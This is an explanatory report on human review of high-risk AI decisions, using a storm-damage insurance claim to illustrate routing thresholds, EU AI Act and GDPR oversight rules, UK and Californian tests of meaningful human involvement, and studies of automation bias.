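# Human review of high-risk AI decisions: which tasks need it and how the thresholds are set

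## The requirement for human review and where it comes from

Human review of AI decisions means that a person checks, approves or can overturn what an AI system proposes. Laws and company policies now require it for many decisions in which an error could do serious harm, such as lending and hiring. The requirement leaves open which tasks need a person at all and which individual cases within those tasks the person has to see. People often confuse these two questions.

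### One storm claim, two questions

A storm tears tiles off a roof, and the homeowner sends the insurer a €4,000 claim with photographs and a roofer's estimate. An AI system reads the documents, checks that the policy covers wind damage, and proposes paying or refusing the claim. It also gives a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the proposal is to be right. Suppose it proposes payment with a score of 0.93.

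The proposal can wrongly approve a claim the insurer does not owe, perhaps because the tiles had come loose years before the storm, or wrongly refuse one it does owe, leaving the homeowner without money to repair the roof. Wrongful refusals tend to come to light because homeowners complain. People rarely report overpayments, so an insurer that learns of errors only through complaints will miss most of its wrongful approvals.

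Classification means deciding whether a task, such as settling storm claims, is one in which errors could seriously harm people. Someone has to decide this once, for the system or the task as a whole, preferably before the first claim comes in. If the answer is yes, the task is labeled "high-risk" and becomes subject to certain duties, including human oversight. The size of any one claim does not affect the classification.

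The other question comes up with every claim: does it go to a claims handler, or does the insurer pay it without human review? A routing rule decides this, usually with a threshold (or cut-off), the value or score at which handling switches from automatic to human. The insurer might pay automatically whenever the system proposes payment, the claim is under €5,000 and the score is at least 0.90, and send everything else to a handler. Under that rule, the insurer automatically pays the roof claim, which is for €4,000 and has a score of 0.93. If the insurer raises the score threshold to 0.95, the same claim goes to a handler, although nothing about the roof, the policy or the legal status of the system has changed.

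Classification is mostly a judgement about stakes, while routing depends more on calculation. To route files, the insurer needs to know how often the system errs at each score, what each kind of error costs, and how many files its handlers can read properly in a day. The scores must also be calibrated, which means that about ninety-three of every hundred proposals scored 0.93 should turn out right. If only eighty do, a threshold of 0.90 lets through far more errors than the scores imply.

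Whether a system is legally classed as high-risk does not determine which of its decisions need human review. Most of the cases a high-risk system handles may be ones that any clerk would approve, and a system outside every legal list can still make a decision that seriously harms someone.

Different companies may also be responsible for the two answers. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls them developers and users. Here a software company might be the provider and the insurer the deployer, though an insurer that builds its own system is both. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, the provider assesses whether the system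 is high-risk, and public authorities supervise the assessment. It depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The insurer is the more natural choice to set the routing rule, since it pays the claims and employs the handlers. However, a deployer that changes a system's purpose from a harmless one to a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties.

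### Research on levels of automation

Engineers were asking how to divide work between a person and a computer long before any law on AI existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Because no robot could do such work alone and failures under water were expensive, they favoured giving the operator modest help from a computer and keeping higher-level planning and decisions with the person.

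Later researchers remember the report mainly for its scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts, ignoring the person. The middle levels matter most for human review. In the usual later wording, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards. If the handler of the roof claim is off sick, the payment is held up at level 5 but still goes out at level 6.

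A single level of automation is too coarse for a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An insurer could have a machine read every photograph and estimate every repair, but leave a person to decide whether to pay. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge a system first by its effects on the people who work with it: their mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a bad decision were secondary criteria. They chose this order because they had observed that automation changes people's work and does not merely replace it. A claims handler who used to decide claims and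 now checks a machine's decisions has a different job, and may do it less well than the old one.

Levels of automation soon appeared in official guidance. In *Automation* (2003), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, included a table of them in its design standard. Researchers also studied systems in which the division of labour changes. In *Human automation interaction research*, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) trace the origins of this "adaptive automation", along with methods for reading the operator's state, which a system can use to determine when to take over work or hand it back. A routing rule is similar but simpler, and its trigger is usually a feature of the case rather than of the person.

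All of this was advice on good design, and an engineer could read it and conclude that a given task needed no person. The idea that a person *must* take part comes from other sources, the oldest of which is data-protection law.

### Data protection and autonomous weapons

In 1978, France passed a data-protection law that barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile. It also barred public bodies and companies from basing such an assessment on a profile alone. The European Union took up the idea in its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if the decisions had legal or other significant effects and the processing evaluated something about the person, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

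In 1992, when the directive was still a draft, the European Commission justified the article by warning that a computer's output looks objective, so an official may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Yet the article's remedy is to put an official in charge of that output, and this tension has never been fully resolved.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, keeps the right in Article 22. It permits some fully automated decisions, for instance where a contract makes them necessary or the person has explicitly consented, but in those two cases the person can demand human intervention. Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its scope depends heavily on how that word is interpreted. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that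 the member states had agreed their position for talks on a package that would amend the GDPR. That package is a separate proposal from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law.

The debate on autonomous weapons came later and was much more public. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on weapons able to select and attack targets without human intervention. The report classified weapons by the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it can act by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, it acts without human command or oversight. The same month, the US Department of Defense issued a directive that required weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The following year the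 British campaign group Article 36 proposed a stricter-sounding test, "meaningful human control", and in 2014 states began discussing such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva.

The campaigners used the word "meaningful" to clarify a point that the 1995 directive had left vague. A soldier who presses a button because a light comes on is formally in the loop, but that means very little if the soldier has no time to think and no other information. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude such cases. A claims handler with four hundred files and an "approve all" button faces the same problem. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission used the phrases "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" in its ethics guidelines for AI in general, and in 2021 the Commission proposed a law.

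### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk, ranging from practices that the Act bans to systems with little or no risk. High-risk systems are one level below the banned practices. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates a person's credit, and safety components of products such as surgical robots. A system can be classified as high-risk through a list of uses in an annex to the Act or through EU product-safety law.

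The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which roughly means that competent people can understand, monitor, override and stop them. The Act applies to systems because of their purpose, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers individual decisions because of their effect on a person. The Act therefore classifies systems but does very little to determine which cases a person must review. It sets no threshold for review, such as a claim value or confidence score, and leaves that choice to the companies and public bodies concerned.

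The oversight duty does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both dates. The duty will now apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

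| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, governance, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, but not the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including one on AI "nudification" tools |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, human oversight included, for listed uses |
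| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products |

The official reasons for the delay were missing technical standards and national authorities that governments had been slow to set up. Standards matter because the law presumes that a system complies if it conforms to them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation.

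The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the completion of the standards. According to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), by the leasing federation Leaseurope, a transition period would have begun once the standards were in place, with 2 December 2027 as the latest possible date for listed uses. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the duties will apply even if the standards are not ready.

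The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes largely cosmetic and argues that the EU only gained time. This seems about right for human oversight of listed uses such as credit scoring, since the start date moved but the duty stayed the same. The reform goes further for products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product-safety law already gives equal protection, and in those areas it can limit the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight.

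No later change to the high-risk dates had emerged by late November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still gave 2 December 2027 as the start of a related duty, which requires certain deployers of listed systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. The Commission is taking comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

The high-risk duties cover a system that was on the market or in use before the start date that applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The first unit of a given type and model determines when the system reached the market, so a provider that sells one copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that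 uses one of the older copies must still comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which has no such grace period and already applies when a machine alone turns down a loan.

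## What counts as a human in the loop

People use "human in the loop" for very different jobs, such as labeling examples for a system that is still learning, or being a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose distinguishing such roles causally, by what happens to the decision if the person does nothing.

### Gates and switches

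A person is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on* the loop if the process produces decisions when nobody outside it steps in, but the person can prevent, change or override a decision or alter the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

Baum and Laux argue that a person's role differs in kind between a mandatory sign-off and a timed veto, although the ten-level scale of automation puts the two next to each other, at levels 5 and 6. With a mandatory sign-off, an insurer cannot pay a roof claim until a handler clicks "approve", so the handler is in the loop even if they click without reading. With a timed veto, the payment goes out after ten minutes unless the handler stops it.

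A weekly audit also gives a human some control over the system. An auditor who reads last week's files on Friday is too late to change those decisions, but can change how the system treats later claims, for instance by having it retrained. Baum and Laux call this *asynchronous* control, as opposed to the *synchronous* control of someone who can act before a decision takes effect. A long delay does not by itself make control asynchronous. If the insurer held the week's payments until Friday evening and the auditor could stop any of them first, the audit would be synchronous.

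In the *anticipatory* mode, a person sets limits before the system runs. A self-driving car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, but someone can adjust beforehand how readily it brakes. The insurer likewise sets limits of €5,000 and 0.90 for automatic payment. Baum and Laux count this as control only if the person can look at the results and revise the limits while the system is in service, and as ordinary design otherwise.

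| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Role | Can the person change this claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory sign-off | No decision | In the loop | Yes |
| Ten-minute veto | The payment goes out | On the loop, synchronous | Yes, for ten minutes |
| Weekly audit | The payment has already gone out | On the loop, asynchronous | No, only later claims |
| Limits set in advance | The payment goes out if it meets the limits | On the loop, anticipatory | No |

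The label also depends on which decisions count as part of the process. Under the insurer's routing rule, claims sent to the handler cannot proceed without them, while the rest are paid automatically. The handler therefore fits neither definition for claims handling as a whole. An insurer that advertises a human in the loop may be describing only a small share of its decisions.

These definitions describe a position, which someone can hold without being useful. Baum and Laux define a human *overseer* more strictly, as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. They admit it is hard to say how much reduction is enough. By this definition, an overseer is always on the loop. Having to click "approve" on every file does not make a handler an overseer, and a well-prepared supervisor with a stop button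 may protect homeowners better.

One person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux see this as a conflict of interest because the overseer is then checking a process that includes their own work. If an organisation cannot avoid this, Baum and Laux suggest having somebody else review patterns across many decisions.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly binds the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the wording as of July 2026, the system must enable its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The storm-claim system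 is only an illustration here, since the article applies only to high-risk systems.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. A claims handler might need to know that the system reads repair estimates accurately but often gets the age of a roof wrong, and should be able to notice if refusals suddenly double. The provider may lack some of this information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on hiring systems built on another company's language model. They warn that the provider of the hiring system may not get the technical information it needs from the model's maker, and that the employer may then struggle to oversee the system.

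**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The Act requires only that the provider enable handlers to remain aware of the bias, and a handler can know about it and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company does not control an insurer's daily quota of files.

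To **interpret the output correctly**, the handler should know that 0.93 is the system's confidence in its own proposal, not the probability that wind caused the damage. Someone who confused the two would misread every proposed refusal.

Overseers must be able to decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The power to reverse matters most for refusals, because the insurer can usually still correct them after sending the letter.

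The human reviewer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, using a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. For a claims system, that could mean that new claims wait for a handler and no refusals go out.

None of the five abilities requires a person to look at every decision, and the power to override or stop a running system clearly works like a switch. This supports Baum and Laux's view that oversight under Article 14 means having a person on the loop. But the clause on automation bias singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions, so the drafters also had people in the loop in mind.

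### The two-person rule and the deployer's duties

Article 14 requires human confirmation before action in only one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A colleague who merely countersigns would not count as the second person. The rule has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. It does not apply in those fields if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

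*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months and, for uses listed in the Act, tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

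The deployer remains free to organise its staff. Neither article limits the number of files per reviewer or sets a minimum time for each, although "necessary support" arguably includes enough time. Article 26 also bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of a system that identifies people in recorded footage. The word "solely" comes from data-protection law, where its meaning has been in dispute for years.

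### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the regulation does not define the word. Its preamble gives the example of an online credit application that a system refuses without any human intervention. If "solely" is read literally, a single click by a clerk would take a decision outside the article.

In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data-protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Someone who routinely applies a machine's result without influencing it does not count as a human in the loop. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

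The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), addressed a different aspect of the problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose its data on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its business partners made the actual decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, the difficulty was whether a score could be a decision, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.

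The German court that referred *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) to the CJEU saw a gap in SCHUFA's argument. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not explain it because it lacked the information. The CJEU closed the gap by holding that the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

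The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes this to mean that bank staff made no difference, because they followed the score almost every time. The rate at which a company's reviewers agree with its system therefore becomes legal evidence, but it is ambiguous, because a reviewer who agrees with 98% of proposals may be careless or may be checking a very good system.

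The ruling could apply to the storm claim if the insurer bought a fraud score from an outside company and the insurer's claim handlers refused nearly every claim with a bad score. The scoring company would then arguably be making automated decisions about homeowners it had never dealt with.

### The British and Californian tests

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not qualify.

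Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A British insurer may generally let a machine refuse a storm claim on its own, provided the insurer informs the homeowner and allows them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The UK data-protection regulator opened a consultation on guidance for the new rules on 31 March 2026.

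The same Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stepped in but never looked at it.

California's test is more concrete. The state privacy agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology. Those rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Significant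 decisions cover lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Insurance is not on the list, so a Californian insurer could settle the roof claim without meeting this test.

Where the rules do apply, the business must notify people before using the technology and generally let them opt out, though in many cases it can instead offer an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. A business whose reviewers pass the test avoids these duties. The EU and British rules on automated decisions work the same way, so companies have a reason to overstate what their reviewers do. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes human review in the UK as both a factor in whether a decision is solely automated and a compliance task in its own right. LOTI wants it to be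 "timely, meaningful, and competent".

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a person in the loop does not make that person's involvement meaningful (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). In the committee's view, the reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government who writes in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

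These recommendations have no legal force. The committee also proposed prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The government had two months to reply. Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

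### How a gate can fail every condition

Five conditions recur across these tests: information, competence, time, authority and independence. The AI Act, the EU guidelines and the Californian regulations all cover information, competence and authority. Legal texts leave out time more often than the other conditions, and Crick is the most explicit about it. The Joint Committee puts the most weight on independence.

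Suppose this time the system proposes refusing the roof claim because it treats moss under the displaced tiles as a sign that they were loose before the storm. The insurer's rule sends every proposed refusal to a handler, and none can go out without the handler's click, so the handler is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition.

The handler's screen shows the proposal, the score and a two-line summary, but not the photographs. Nobody has taught the handler how storms damage roofs or what the score means. The handler has to clear 400 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each without a break, though doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly spent far less time on each refusal they signed in bulk. The handler can approve a proposal at once but needs a supervisor's consent to reject it, and each rejection counts against a performance target.

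The handler's review also lacks independence, because everything the handler knows about the roof comes from the system. Baum and Laux test for independence by asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement by other means. The handler could not, because the summary mentions the moss but leaves out the roofer's estimate, which dates the damage to the night of the storm.

Fixing one condition does little while the others still fail. If the insurer adds the photographs to the screen, the handler has no time to study them. If it also cuts the workload to forty files a day, the handler can study them but cannot tell storm damage from wear. Even after training, the handler would still need the supervisor's consent.

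In the EU, the refusal would probably count as solely automated despite the handler's click. The insurer would then have to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22, most likely the one for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, and the homeowner could demand human intervention. In the UK, the homeowner could demand the same under the new safeguards. Neither law helps the homeowner if the insurer just sends the file back to the same handler with the same screen.

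## Why require a human, and whether reviewers catch errors

Suppose the insurer fixes every problem with its refusal desk, so that the handler sees the photographs, knows how storms damage roofs, has forty files a day and can overrule the system without asking anyone. Whether homeowners would then be better off is an empirical question, but lawmakers have mostly assumed that they would be. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight. He found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that it works. When they do cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually do so to warn that people rely on them too much.

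### Two arguments for the requirement

The usual case for a human reviewer is about accuracy. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. The system makes errors that seriously harm people.
2. A person who looks at its output can tell when it is wrong.
3. That person is free to act on what they see.
4. The harm they prevent outweighs the cost of the review and the new errors they add.

All four have to hold for the same task. A radiologist's ability to spot a misread scan is not evidence that a claims handler can spot an incorrect roof assessment.

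The other argument, which does not depend on accuracy, is that a homeowner who loses €4,000 is owed a person who can explain the refusal, listen to circumstances the claim form didn't cover, and change the decision if they matter. Scholars disagree about how far this goes. Green cites Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis, and Huq, who has doubts about a general right to a human decision. He also cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones.

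Having a human present is not enough to make someone answerable for a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for human control: the system's behaviour must respond to human reasons ("tracking"), and it must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it ("tracing"). A handler who clicks through refusals without seeing the photographs clearly fails both the second condition and a test of accuracy.

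If human review makes decisions slightly worse, guaranteeing every homeowner a human decision-maker means that some lose money the insurer owed them. Someone may accept that trade-off for prison sentences and not for roof claims, but they have to know roughly how large the loss is, so they need the same evidence as everyone else about how review affects decisions.

### Machine errors and human errors

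The premise that systems make harmful errors is the easiest to support. Green lists algorithms in courts, schools, policing and welfare with high error rates, and many that were biased against women, minorities or people on low incomes. He also acknowledges evidence that algorithms make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. A system's error rate alone is therefore little help in deciding whether to require a human. If the insurer's system wrongly refuses 3% of claims and its handlers, working alone, would wrongly refuse 6%, a handler is a useful check only if they can recognise the system's mistakes without adding too many of their own.

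Accurate systems can also do harm. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built two versions of an AI adviser for an experiment on hiring and lending. The "generic" version used applicants' gender and nationality, and the "fair" version ignored both. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the generic version was correct for 91.7% of borrowers and the fair one for 84.5%, though they kept no separate data for a final test. A reviewer looking only for wrong predictions would have found fewer in the discriminatory version.

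### Whether reviewers notice

The best-known experiment on wrong advice comes from breast imaging. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

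| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so part of the drop may come from losing a helpful hint. The error rate was also artificial, since a hospital is unlikely to buy a system that misreads 30% of images. But reviewers may not catch a larger share of errors from a more accurate system, because it gives them less reason to doubt the next suggestion.

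Other medical studies had similar results. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but misled them on hard cases. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though they may still have made fewer errors in total than they would have alone.

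*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online crowdworkers, who earn more by working fast and had no stake in the question, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey attributes this to many participants having no incentive to check the advice properly. The mammogram experiment does not fit this pattern, since its participants were radiologists reading mammograms and they still showed the bias. The point about incentives still seems right, and it is a problem for an insurer, because a daily quota gives its handlers a reason to hurry even though they know the work well.

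The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. Many approval screens also make rejection more work, since accepting a proposal takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form.

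*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI system's output. Some who changed their rating said the system had drawn attention to something they had missed, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. Some trainees kept their rating and changed only how confident they were, mainly because they trusted the system. A reviewer can therefore become more confident in a decision without having looked at the image again.

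Reviewers' ability to notice errors can also decline over time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that people are poor at long stretches of passive monitoring and that using AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes how this could happen to pathologists. As AI takes over routine blood and tissue smears, they see less of the full range of cells and may lose the ability to recognise the system's errors. Similarly, if an insurer automates every easy claim, new handlers no longer see the files that would teach them what ordinary storm damage looks like.

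### Free to disagree, but not selectively

The JRC experiment tested reviewers who could overrule the machine without penalty. Gaudeul and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up sets of four numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a borrowed sum to return after it had tripled in value. These tasks stood in for job performance and loan repayment. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each saw twelve pairs of these people and chose one applicant from each pair. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third chose unaided, a third saw grades from the fair system, and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

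The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Those who chose without a system somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, while those who used the discriminatory system discriminated against women. The fair system did not reduce bias based on nationality.

Yet participants often went against the AI's advice. Even when the grades clearly separated two applicants, they picked the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The AI could still shift the overall outcome, because a weak influence on every decision is enough to do that. But people resisted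 good advice about as readily as bad, and the accuracy argument needs reviewers who reject the wrong outputs and keep the right ones.

In a later hiring experiment at the University of Washington, people followed the system more readily. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The team simulated the AI to control the amount of bias, and participants' choices mirrored that bias. In both experiments, the bias affected the final decision.

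One reason may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single file. A handler cannot tell from one refusal that the system refuses women's claims more often than men's. Finding that pattern requires comparing many decisions, but no greater skill at assessing roofs.

Reviewers who are formally allowed to override a system may also not feel able to do so at work. The JRC team interviewed thirteen of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. Thirteen volunteers are a small sample, but their request for clearer guidance on when to override the system is plausible. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

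Judges are among the most independent reviewers, and in the US they can ignore a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk. Green reviews studies from several US jurisdictions in which judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people before trial and detained them instead. They were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. Green also reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a tool that scores families for risk, though he considers such successful use of discretion the exception.

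### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

A single experiment cannot show whether human review is worth having in general. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

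People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27), as a reviewer does when approving or refusing a claim. For tasks such as writing or drawing, the estimate was positive (0.19) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The most useful result for anyone deciding whether to require a reviewer concerns relative strength. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI gave a combination better than either (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone was stronger, adding people made things worse than leaving it alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments makes this concrete, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks:

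- In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI 69%, four points below the machine.
- In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%, seventeen points above the machine.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. If so, requiring human review works best where a company's staff are still better than the system, which is also where the company has the least justification for automating. Where the system is already better, giving an ordinary reviewer the final decision is likely to lower accuracy. But companies also automate to save money, and a cheap system that is worse than the staff it replaces is a good candidate for review.

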